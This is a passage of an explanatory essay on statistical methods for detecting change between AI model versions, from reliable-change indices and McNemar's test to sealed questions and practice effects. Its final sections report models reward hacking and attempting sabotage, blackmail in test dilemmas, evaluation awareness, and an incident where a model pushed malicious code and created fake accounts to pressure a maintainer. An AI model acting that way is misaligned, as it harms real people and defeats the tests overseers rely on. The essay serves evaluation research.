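| Questions left after exclusions | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 321 | 306 |
| Reliably worse | 270 | 254 |
| Net improvement | 51 | 52 |

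On these figures, the small gain in accuracy is what remained after much larger gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Llama 3.1 got worse at more physics questions than it improved on, and Qwen 3 did the same in law, although both made net gains in the other three subjects. Random false alarms should not concentrate losses in one subject like this, so the subject results are some of the study's better evidence that real changes occurred.

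For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the index with a method that takes only one answer per question, with randomness turned off. The single-answer method flagged 329 questions as changed, but the index classed 83 of them (25%) as unchanged. The single-answer method also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that the index classed as changed. The paper reports a false alarm for 25% of unchanged questions, but 83 is 25% of the flagged questions and only about 5% of the unchanged ones.

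A single answer loses information because the model's most likely answer may stay the same when the chance of a right answer falls from 90% to 60%. But the 25% and 42% are error rates only if the index itself is correct, and for many questions it isn't.

### How much of the movement was noise?

The problem comes from using one standard error for every question. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, its score over ten independent answers has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or 0.158. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 0.22, which is larger than Cacioli's cut-off of 0.167 for Llama. The next table shows how often a question would pass the two-answer cut-off if the two versions were equally likely to answer it correctly.

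| True chance of a right answer in both versions | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.20 | 46% |
| 90% | 0.13 | 24% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 1% |

For questions of middling difficulty, the index gives a false alarm about half the time instead of the intended 5%. Cacioli's standard error of measurement (SEM) is so small because it averages over all 2,000 questions, including 1,430 that Llama 3 always got right or always got wrong, which add almost no noise. Blampied's warning that the SEM depends on the group it is calculated from is especially relevant here, because the easy and impossible questions lower the cut-off for the uncertain ones.

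The high reliabilities are misleading for a similar reason. Reliability compares the noise with the differences between questions, and those differences are large here because the questions range from trivial to impossible. Cacioli calculates that three answers per question would give a reliability of 0.90. That may be enough to tell hard questions from easy ones, but the standard error of a change would be 0.41 on a question the model gets right half the time.

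Cacioli acknowledges that using a single standard error is a simplification. He reports that using separate standard errors for different levels of difficulty flagged even more changes, and concludes that the main analysis was conservative. It may be conservative for questions with accuracy near 0% or 100%, where real noise is low, but it can't be for those in the middle, because the noise in ten independent answers follows directly from the chance of getting each one right.

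The exclusions push the percentages up as well. A question that Llama 3 always got wrong stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 got it right at least once. Of the 952 remaining Llama questions, 382 were ones that Llama 3 had always got right or always got wrong, so they qualified only because their scores had changed. Regression to the mean also raises the percentages, at both ends of the scale. Among the questions with the lowest Llama 3 scores, 163 reliably improved and none got worse, while among those with the highest scores, 105 got worse and none improved.

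The Llama results are also inconsistent. Cacioli reports 321 improvements and 270 declines, which add up to 591 of the 952 questions, or 62.1%, and he uses that percentage when he compares the two pairs. Elsewhere he says that 426 questions changed, or 44.7%. The lower figure conflicts with his cut-off, because a change of two answers in ten is enough to pass it, and he reports that 56.4% of the questions changed by at least that much.

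Cacioli ran a permutation test, which reshuffles the data to see what chance would produce. His description and results suggest that he swapped the version labels on each question's whole block of ten answers. A swap turns an improvement into an equally large decline, so the number of flagged questions never changes. The test can show that improvements outnumber declines, but not that the changes are larger than noise.

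The reported limits fit this reading. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 560 Qwen questions improved or declined, the number of improvements would exceed 299, the paper's limit, only about 5% of the time. The 306 improvements exceed that limit, and the 254 declines do not. Cacioli concludes that chance could have produced the declines, but improvements and declines must add up to 560, so they could never both have exceeded 299.

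For Llama, both counts appear to exceed a limit of 229. But that limit applies to 426 changed questions, and the counts come from the set of 591. The limit for that set would be about 315, which only the number of improvements would exceed.

Even so, noise can't explain all the movement. About 472 of the 560 flagged Qwen questions changed by at least four answers in ten. Chance would produce changes that large in at most about 75 of the 652 questions, even if every question had been at 50%, the noisiest level. Only 88 of the flagged changes were smaller, so at least 166 of the 254 declines were that large. Cacioli's main finding, that there are real gains and losses beneath a small average change, therefore holds for Qwen, but his counts are too high to use as estimates of how many questions really changed.

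### A separate noise level for each question

The basic comparison clinicians use also works for models. A change counts only if it is larger than the same measurement would show if nothing had changed. The single standard error, however, should be dropped. For answers that are simply right or wrong, or honest or dishonest, a better starting point is the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of correct answers out of ten and allows for more noise at 50% than at 99%.

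Testing each question separately this way takes a lot of data. With ten answers from each version, Fisher's exact test usually detects a change only when at least five or six answers shift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 40% to 60% on one question, a developer would need about 95 answers from each version. Across 2,000 questions, a 5% false alarm rate would still allow up to 100 false flags.

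Cacioli suggests a beta-binomial or hierarchical model as an improvement. A hierarchical model has two layers. In the first, each question has its own chance of a correct answer under each version, and the observed answers vary binomially around it. The second describes how the changes in those chances are distributed across questions, including their average and spread. Fitting both together shows how much of the change exceeds binomial noise, even when there is too little data to tell which questions changed.

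For a single question, such a model pulls a doubtful change towards the average change, much as the regression equation does for a patient with an extreme first score. It would greatly shrink a rise from five correct answers to seven but keep most of a fall from ten to none. If a test uses several wordings of each question, as Kaplan's does, the model needs another layer for the wordings.

Free-text answers may not be simply right or wrong. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) estimate the noise by sampling the same system repeatedly, then compare it with the difference after a change of prompt or model. This is a broader form of the null test that Chen and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5, and it works without a reliability coefficient or assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

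Repeated sampling also gives developers a simple way to guard against regression to the mean. To check whether a new version has got worse at the questions the old one handled best, they can use one batch of the old version's answers to choose the questions and a fresh batch to set the baseline. Luck in the first batch then affects which questions they choose but doesn't inflate the baseline.

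## How small a difference between two versions can be detected?

Finding out which individual questions the two versions answer differently takes a great many answers. Detecting a change in the overall score takes far fewer, especially if both versions answer the same questions and the developer compares them question by question.

### Counting the disagreements

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard method is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It sorts the questions into four groups, according to which version got them right. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used it to check whether making a model cheaper to run also makes it less accurate. In one case, they took Llama 3.1 8B and stored part of its working memory as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The original and the compressed model then answered the same 25,282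 questions:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model right** | 9,487 | 1,241 |
| **Original model wrong** | 1,042 | 13,512 |

The two models got the same result on 22,999 questions, which provide no evidence about which model is better. They differed on the other 2,283. If compression did no harm, each model would be equally likely to win each of these, so the original would win about 1,142, give or take 24. It won 1,241, and chance alone would give it at least that many wins only about once in 59,000 tries.

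Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, from 42.4% to 41.6%. Because the two models answered the same questions, the standard error of the difference is 0.19 points, so the drop is more than four standard errors. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error would have been 0.44 points, and a drop of this size would have been doubtful. Separate sets would need over five times as many questions to be as precise.

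Two versions of a model can disagree on many questions without either being less accurate overall. When Kübler and colleagues reran the unmodified model with random sampling turned off, tiny rounding differences still switched 331 answers between right and wrong. Of these changes, 163 were losses and 168 were gains, as one would expect from an unchanged model. Another 8-bit version disagreed with the original on 2,201 questions, almost as many as the damaged version, but its 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains also nearly cancelled out. The method of Rauba and colleagues is designed to detect any difference in a model's answers, so it could flag a harmless change like this.

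The team combined the 25,282 questions from six benchmarks in three ways. The pooled test puts every question into one table, and in simulations it worked best when a loss affected all the benchmarks. The "max drop" test compares the most lopsided benchmark result with simulations of how lopsided the worst of the six would be by chance. It worked best when only one benchmark was affected. Fisher's method, which combines the benchmarks' separate p-values, fell between the two.

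The smallest loss the team counts as detected is 0.3 points, in a compressed copy of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.025, but the team flagged a model if any of three tests passed the 5% threshold, which could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%. The 0.3-point loss no longer passes after a correction for three tests. A 0.6-point loss in another compressed copy of the same model passes easily.

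McNemar's test also needs one result per question. If a developer samples ten answers to each question and treats them as answers to ten separate questions, the p-value will shrink without much new evidence. Kübler and colleagues instead average each model's answers to a question and take the difference between the two averages. They then randomly reverse the signs of these differences many times to see how large an overall difference chance would produce.

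They also suggest saving money by dropping questions whose results rarely change. On one benchmark, this removed almost half the questions and kept 89% of the disagreements caused by the 8-bit memory. Dropping questions is riskier when looking for drift, because a new kind of dishonesty may appear on a question that the old version always answers honestly.

### A test for drift in values

Kaplan uses the same paired approach to measure values. His tests of self-interest and acceptance of oversight (whether a model accepts being stopped or modified) each have 30 underlying questions, which he calls stems. Another model wrote six wordings of each stem. A third test has 35 harmful requests, each in a single wording. He gave all three tests to Qwen3.5-9B, with and without its step-by-step reasoning, and to Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase.

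To get a confidence interval, he draws 30 stems at random from the original 30, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. He keeps all the answers to a stem's six wordings together, so they count as one unit of evidence. He then calculates the difference between the two versions and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval.

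Thirty stems is a small number for bootstrapping, the resampling method used here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that bootstrapped intervals perform poorly on small tests. Kaplan's null tests are reassuring. He compared two samples from each of 40 model set-ups on all three tests, and only 3 of the 120 intervals excluded zero, when chance alone should produce about six. But the intervals could still be too narrow when a few stems change a lot and the rest stay the same, because null tests only cover cases where nothing has changed.

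The minimum detectable drift follows from the standard error. A measured change has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. If the true drift were exactly that large, noise would push the result below the threshold half the time. For the test to detect it 80% of the time, the true drift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Detecting it 90% of the time would require a drift 16% larger than that.

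The table shows the minimum detectable drift, in percentage points, for comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no change:

| | Self-interest | Acceptance of oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

The test of self-interest is most precise for Qwen with reasoning on because that model gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and rates close to 0% or 100% vary less by chance. Qwen without reasoning gives the aligned answer about 85% of the time, and Llama about 63%. However, the test can barely measure an improvement on a rate of 95%. The harmful requests give the least precise results because there are only 35 of them, with no alternative wordings.

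Only one of these nine combinations could reliably detect a 4-point loss like the one in the invented honesty test.

### More questions, more answers or a better grader?

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many stems. If a test with 30 stems can detect a drift of 10.8 points, a test with 120 can detect one of 5.4. Kaplan estimates he would need 50 to 140 stems to detect a 5-point drift in self-interest in Llama or in Qwen without reasoning.

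A more consistent grader would help much less. When Kaplan's grader scored the same 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variance when he compared two versions' answers to the same prompt. Even at 16%, a perfectly consistent grader would reduce the standard error by less than a tenth, the same reduction as adding six or seven stems. The share was 8% in a related study of answer quality, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026).

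Scoring the same replies twice with one grader shows how consistent that grader is, but not how much the result depends on the choice of grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also counts the variation from the choice of grader and prompt wording. In its applications to safety and political ideology, this made the standard errors two to three times as large as the usual ones. Using the same grader and prompts for both versions should remove much of this variation, but a different grader might still find a larger or smaller drift.

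The developer could also collect more answers to each question. Wang finds that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if each model attempts every problem once and the results are not paired by problem, two models typically have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the results reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts at each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

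How much Kaplan would gain from collecting more answers per stem depends on whether the drift is the same across stems. He already has 12 answers per stem from each version. When he compared two versions of Qwen that behaved almost identically with reasoning on, nearly all the noise came from randomness in the answers and the grader, so more answers would have helped about as much as more stems. Without reasoning, Qwen's answers changed a great deal after training on harmful advice, and much more on some stems than on others. By a calculation from his figures, randomness accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in that result, so more answers could remove at most a quarter of the variance, while more stems would reduce all of it.

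### How large a change could the test have missed?

A non-significant result may mean that a version has hardly changed or that the test was too imprecise to tell. To distinguish these cases, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. He uses 90% because the bound combines two tests, one for a fall and one for a rise, each with a 5% error rate.

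Two of his results show why this matters. With reasoning on, Qwen trained on 75% harmful medical advice showed no significant change in self-interest relative to a copy trained only on correct advice. The estimate was −1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. He also found no significant change after training Llama on correct advice, but the estimate was −2.2 points, with an interval from −8.6 to +4.2. The bound there is 8.6 points, and a loss of 5 points remains quite possible. Reporting only "no significant change" in both cases would hide this difference.

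Even the tighter bound needs some caution because it does not include variation between servers. The two copies of Qwen ran on different servers, and results for the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A developer can avoid this problem by running both versions on the same server.

A bound is most convincing when the developer decides in advance how large a change would be acceptable. In his earlier study of answer quality, Kaplan set a limit of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale before the experiment. Using 220 prompts, he found that compressing a model's weights to 4 bits changed its quality by an amount within that limit. In the drift study, he calculated the bounds afterwards, so they show how large a change the data can rule out but don't test a limit set beforehand.

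A change can also be statistically significant and still fall within the acceptable range. The puzzle benchmark *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' scores in English and Korean. McNemar's test showed a significant difference for four models, but all the differences were below 5 points, within the study's limit of 10. That limit may be reasonable for comparing puzzles in two languages, but it would be far too high for a loss of honesty between releases.

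### Rare behaviours

These methods work best for behaviours that occur fairly often. Suppose that an old version gives a seriously harmful answer 0.4% of the time and a new one 0.9% of the time. The number of independent answers needed from each version, for an 80% chance of detecting the change, is

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This comes to about 4,000, the figure that Kaplan gives. With that many answers, the developer would expect about 16 failures from the old version and 36 from the new one. With 500 answers from each, the expected numbers would be two and four or five, which chance could easily reverse.

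The answers also have to be independent. In Kaplan's data, similarity between answers to the same stem multiplied the variance by up to three, which would raise the requirement to about 12,000. He notes that one well-known test of misalignment has only eight questions. Thousands of answers to those eight would give very precise rates for them but little information about other questions.

The number of answers needed rises quickly as the behaviour becomes rarer. By the same formula, detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 answers per version, and detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000 takes ten times as many. Even if none of 2,000 independent answers is a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, with 95% confidence.

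In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several models. When they took only each model's most likely answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Two versions of one model could differ in the same way and still get identical scores on a test that samples only a few answers per request.

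Some methods can estimate rare failures with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues make a less safe copy of the model, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original was than the copy to produce it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than sampling the original directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, run a small test and use the prompts most likely to cause a failure to forecast the risk across up to a thousand times as many prompts.

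*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that can estimate failure rates near 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled answers. The method compares a model before and after safety training to measure how the training changed the probability of each next token, then reverses that change and pushes it further until failures become common. In one example, 124 of 1,024 answers from the altered model failed. The researchers used the token probabilities in those 124 answers to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as the alteration gets weaker, then extrapolated back to the original models.

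This method would be useful for spotting a large increase in a very rare failure, but less useful for slow drift. Its estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate in 37 of 41 cases, so it could miss a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, which is a factor of 2.25. It also requires both models to split text into tokens the same way, which successive generations may not do.

### Testing many traits at once

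Combining many traits into one score gives the developer more data, but it can hide a change in one trait, as it did with self-interest in Kaplan's preliminary run. If seven traits count equally, an 18-point fall in one lowers the average by only 2.6 points. Across the 47 stems in that run, which covered all seven traits, the overall change was −2.6 points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.4).

The same thing can happen with abilities. One of the compressed models tested by Kübler and colleagues lost only 0.1 points overall, and the pooled test did not flag it. But on a set of difficult science questions, it lost 17 that the original had answered correctly and gained only 4. The max drop test flagged this (p = 0.014). Since the team tested 13 compressed or pruned models, one result like this could still be chance.

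Testing each trait separately avoids the averaging problem but produces more false alarms. With a 5% false alarm rate per trait, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30% for seven independent traits and 64% for 20. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of traits, but it makes real changes harder to detect. For 20 traits, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors, and the developer needs about 90% more stems per trait to detect the same drift.

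Comparing many versions causes the same problem, since six versions make 15 pairs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compares six models on 1,497 shared questions and concludes that a reliable ranking requires pairing results by question and correcting for multiple comparisons.

A developer can detect smaller differences by choosing a few important traits in advance and using the rest only to look for possible problems. Any apparent change in those other traits then needs a second test with new questions, because the largest apparent change is probably partly due to chance. Kaplan wrote new question stems for self-interest after his preliminary run, and the 18-point fall shrank to 12. The new 95% interval, from 8 to 17 points, still excluded zero.

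## How can repeated testing hide a decline?

A precise test can still miss a decline if people get better at taking it. *Practice Effects and Long Delays* puts the average gain from repeating a cognitive test at almost a quarter of a standard deviation. Gains on memory tests can be much larger. On one word-learning test, people who came back after about three weeks recalled eight more words in total over five attempts than on their first visit.

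Some of the gain comes from remembering the content. Elman, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing*, point out that people may remember parts of a story from an earlier session. They are very unlikely to remember strings of digits, yet scores on digit tests can improve too. That gain probably comes from familiarity with the setting. People are less anxious the second time and may have found a strategy that works. This may be why people with severe memory problems can still benefit from practice. It also helps explain why practice effects persist when the clinician switches to a parallel form, which has the same format but new items.

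Practice can hide part of a decline even when scores are falling. If a patient's memory has worsened by 6 points and practice adds 4, the clinician sees a loss of only 2. *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research* therefore counts a smaller decline, as well as an improvement, as a possible practice effect.

Studies that test only for improvement will miss a decline hidden by practice. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Using practice effects for targeted trials or sub-group analysis in Alzheimer's disease*, counted a practice effect whenever a patient's second score was at least as good as the first. By that definition, 39.0% of patients with Alzheimer's disease and 53.3% of those with mild cognitive impairment (measurable problems that barely affect daily life) showed one. But the definition leaves out everyone whose decline was larger than their practice gain. It also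 counts people who scored low the first time by chance, since an unchanged patient would meet it about half the time through noise alone.

The second score still had some predictive value. Alzheimer's patients who did not improve also declined faster on a separate clinical rating that depends much less on practice. *Beyond retest gains* cites a review that links small practice gains to later cognitive decline, so the lack of an expected gain can itself be a warning.

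Even a small gain matters when a diagnosis depends on a cut-off. On a bell curve, 6.7% of people score more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average. If practice raises everyone's score by a quarter of a standard deviation, only 4.0% remain below that cut-off, and two in five of the original low scorers are no longer detected.

### Comparing patients with newcomers

To measure practice while ability may be falling, researchers can recruit replacement participants. These are people of the same age and background as the returning participants who are taking the test for the first time. Ageing should affect both groups equally, so any advantage of the returning group should come from practice. There is one complication. People who come back are often healthier than those who drop out, and would probably have scored higher anyway. The formula subtracts this advantage:

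**practice effect = (returners' second score − newcomers' first score) − (returners' first score − full starting group's first score)**

Sanderson-Cimino, Elman and colleagues (2022), in *Practice Effects in Mild Cognitive Impairment Increase Reversion Rates*, applied this method to 329 patients with mild cognitive impairment who returned after a year. The original study had not recruited any newcomers, so the team found substitutes in its existing data. They repeatedly drew a random quarter of the returning patients, 5,000 times in all, and matched them with other patients who were the same age at their first test as the returning patients were at their second.

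One of the tests, Trails B, measures how quickly people can join numbers and letters in alternating order:

| Group | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Returning patients, first test | 107.45 |
| Returning patients, second test | 107.73 |
| Matched newcomers, first test | 114.40 |
| Full starting group, first test | 109.76 |

The returning patients took almost exactly as long as they had a year earlier, but without the benefit of practice they would have been noticeably slower. They were 6.67 seconds faster than the newcomers, and had been 2.31 seconds faster than the full group at the start, so the estimated effect of practice is the difference, 4.36 seconds.

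However, the estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% range runs from a practice gain of 19 seconds to a loss of nearly 10 seconds, and the ranges for the other four tests the team corrected also include zero.

Even so, the corrections changed many diagnoses. On the raw scores, 80 of the 329 patients seemed to have recovered. After the team subtracted the practice effects, only 57 did, a reduction of 28.8%. By this method, the other 23 were still impaired, and practice had lifted their scores above the cut-off.

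Subtracting a practice gain from everyone's score was bound to reduce the number of recoveries, so the lower count alone doesn't show that the new diagnoses are better. The team also checked the diagnoses against spinal-fluid measurements of amyloid and tau, two proteins associated with Alzheimer's disease. Of the 18 false recoveries with such data, 13 (72.2%) were positive for at least one protein. The rate was almost the same, 71.4%, among patients who still counted as recovered after the correction, so the protein results don't distinguish false recoveries from real ones.

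Later dementia diagnoses are better evidence. Ten of the 23 patients with false recoveries (43%) eventually developed dementia, compared with eight of the 57 other patients classed as recovered (14%). The correction also raised the hazard ratio, which is the rate of new dementia diagnoses in patients classed as impaired relative to those classed as recovered, from 4.2 to 8.9. Any stricter cut-off would produce part of these results, because it would reclassify the recovered patients with the lowest scores, who are probably at greater risk anyway. The results support a stricter standard at the second test but can't confirm the exact size of the practice effect.

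Elman and colleagues had real newcomers and a much longer study. They followed 1,608 men in the Vietnam Era Twin Study of Aging from their fifties into their seventies, and tested them up to four times at intervals of nearly six years. The study recruited 193 newcomers for the second wave and 124 for the third. Even after gaps this long, some tests showed practice effects:

| Wave | Tests with a significant practice effect, out of 30 | Men with mild impairment, raw scores | Men with mild impairment, corrected scores |
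|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 12 | 12.3% | 15.6% |
| Third | 8 | 15.1% | 18.1% |
| Fourth | 7 | 16.3% | 21.0% |

We would expect one or two of 30 tests to be significant by chance alone. The gains were clearest on memory and visual tasks and ranged from 0.14 to 0.35 standard deviations. Most of the men's scores were falling by the fourth wave, but the correction still raised the rate of impairment by 29%. The increase at the third wave was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

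The fourth-wave figure is the largest, but it depends most on assumptions. The study recruited no newcomers that year, so every man had taken the tests before. The researchers had to use a model to estimate how a first-time participant would have scored, and the model assumes that ability changes steadily with age. If decline speeds up after 70, the model's estimate of how much practice contributed to the men's performance could be wrong.

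### How a model gets practice

Models can get practice on a repeated test through training and their developers' choices. People copy published test questions around the web, often with the answers, and these copies may end up in the next version's training data. A developer who sees a model fail may also write training examples that resemble the failed questions. Even if nobody copies a question, the model can learn to recognise that kind of question and which answers score well.

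Choosing among candidates can also inflate a score, even if none of them was trained on the questions. Suppose ten candidate versions are all honest 90% of the time, and a developer tests them on the same 1,000 questions. If the correlation between any two candidates' scores is 0.5, the best of the ten will typically score about 91%. The extra point is luck, so a developer who releases that candidate and publishes its score will overstate its honesty.

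The remedy is to keep some questions sealed, so that no version can have trained on them and no one has used them to choose a version. Clinicians give the old test to new people, but a developer can give new questions to both the old version and the new one. The old version remains available as long as the developer has kept its weights, so the formula doesn't need the correction for dropout that it needs with patients.

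Here is an invented example, in percentages of correct answers:

| | Public questions | Sealed questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 85 | 83 | 2 |
| New version | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| Change | +5 | +1 | +4 |

The old version scores 2 points higher on the public questions, perhaps because they are slightly easier. The new version scores 6 points higher on them, so the additional gain from exposure is

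(90 − 84) − (85 − 83) = 4 points,

and the public improvement of 5 points shrinks to 1.

That is also the change on the sealed questions alone, so the public questions add nothing to the estimate of real improvement. They are useful for judging how far to trust the published scores, including those of other versions that were never tested on the sealed questions.

Precision depends on the number of sealed questions. With 1,000 questions in each set and a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' scores, the public gain is 5 points, give or take 2.1, which looks like clear progress. The sealed gain is 1 point, give or take 2.3, so the new version might be slightly worse. With only 200 sealed questions, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a real change only if it were about 7 points or more.

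In the invented honesty test, exposure to the questions added 3 points and helped hide a real loss of 4. Sealed questions would have shown a fall of 3 points instead of no change. The remaining 1-point error would have come from the more lenient grader and from noise.

### When the gap is misleading

The calculation assumes that any difference in difficulty between the two sets is the same for both versions. The safest way to arrange this is to write all the questions together and randomly choose which ones to seal. Sealed questions written a year later may cover newer subjects or be harder in ways that affect one version more than the other.

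A gap between one model's scores on public and private tasks is hard to interpret. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that Deng and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes 731 public tasks and 276 from companies' private code. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones. Exposure to the public tasks could explain this 4.9-point gap, but the private code may also be harder to work with. The gap could also be chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 10.3 points. Testing an earlier version of the same model on both sets would help show whether the private tasks are harder, and more private tasks would reduce the noise.

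The old version may also have learned some of the public questions. If so, the 4 points in the example measure only the new version's additional exposure. This doesn't bias the comparison between the two versions, but the old version's public score would also be too high.

An outside tester who runs sealed questions through a company's ordinary service exposes them to the company. A developer can also make the questions a less reliable test without training on them, by repeatedly checking candidates against them and releasing the one that does best. It's safer to open a fresh batch for each release, after choosing the candidate, and run both the old and new versions on it. Developers can still use the old batches later for training or debugging.

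Altering public questions takes less work than writing new ones, but a change in wording can also make a question harder. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale asked four models to write problems they were confident they could solve, then changed the terms and numbers and translated the instructions. GPT-4o judged that it couldn't solve 79% of the altered problems, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale attributes this to memorisation. Human experts removed problems that had become harder, but mixing two languages may have lowered the models' confidence for reasons unrelated to memorisation. The study also measured the models' judgements of their own ability, so it doesn't show how much memorisation had raised their scores.

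### Learning to pass a test of values

New test questions in the same format won't catch every problem. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. Learning to cheat led them to misbehave in other ways too, including attempting sabotage. After ordinary safety training, which consisted of chat conversations, the models behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal.

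Keeping the chat questions secret would not have exposed the problem, because the models had learned to behave well in chats generally. Similarly, a patient stays familiar with the test setting even when the clinician changes the items. The models' good behaviour in chats was real, however, and the mistake would be to treat it as evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models on cases that resembled a test. The test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it can achieve its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the wrong action 22% of the time. The team used Claude to write thousands of similar dilemmas, then trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the wrong action, which reduced the rate only to 15%.

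Training responses worked much better when they also discussed the ethics of the situation. The best set cut the misbehaviour rate on the test to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large cut it to about 1%. But training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, so the test results alone would wrongly suggest that the model's values had greatly improved. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without doing much to remove them.

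They also tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This data was much less like the test, but about 3 million tokens of it worked as well on the test as roughly 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on it also did better in an older version of the audits. Two models can therefore have nearly the same test score and behave quite differently outside the test, depending on how they were trained.

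This also happened with a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them. A developer who tracked only the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

To catch this, a developer has to keep whole kinds of situation out of training, as well as individual questions. If the safety training uses chats, some tests should require the model to use tools. If it uses tempting dilemmas, some tests should measure the same traits in routine work. An improvement that appears only in the kinds of situation used for training is probably narrow, while one that also appears in the others is better evidence that the model has changed more generally.

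### When the model knows it is a test

A model can also recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions. Sealed questions don't prevent this evaluation awareness, because an unfamiliar question may still look artificial. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists evaluation awareness as an important limitation of its tests for sabotage.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard test results can be to interpret. In a cybersecurity exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In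 the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, though no harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the scenario in simulation with several models. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested. They may have become less willing to attack people, or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks.

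Anthropic found a similar improvement when it simulated a different group of incidents, in which Claude unexpectedly had internet access during tests. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at "concerning rates". The improvement is therefore less likely to be specific to one scenario, but this was also a simulation, so the newer models could have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested.

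Suppose, for illustration, that the old and new versions of a model both attack in 30% of runs when they don't suspect a test and in 5% when they do. If the old version suspects a test in 20% of runs, its overall attack rate will be 25%. If the new version suspects a test in 60% of runs, its overall rate will be only 15%. In ordinary use, where neither suspects a test, both would attack in 30% of runs.

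Comparing only the runs in which neither version mentions a test may not solve this, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and the runs in which it stays silent may differ in other ways. What a model says about its situation can also be unreliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test did not lower the attack rate.

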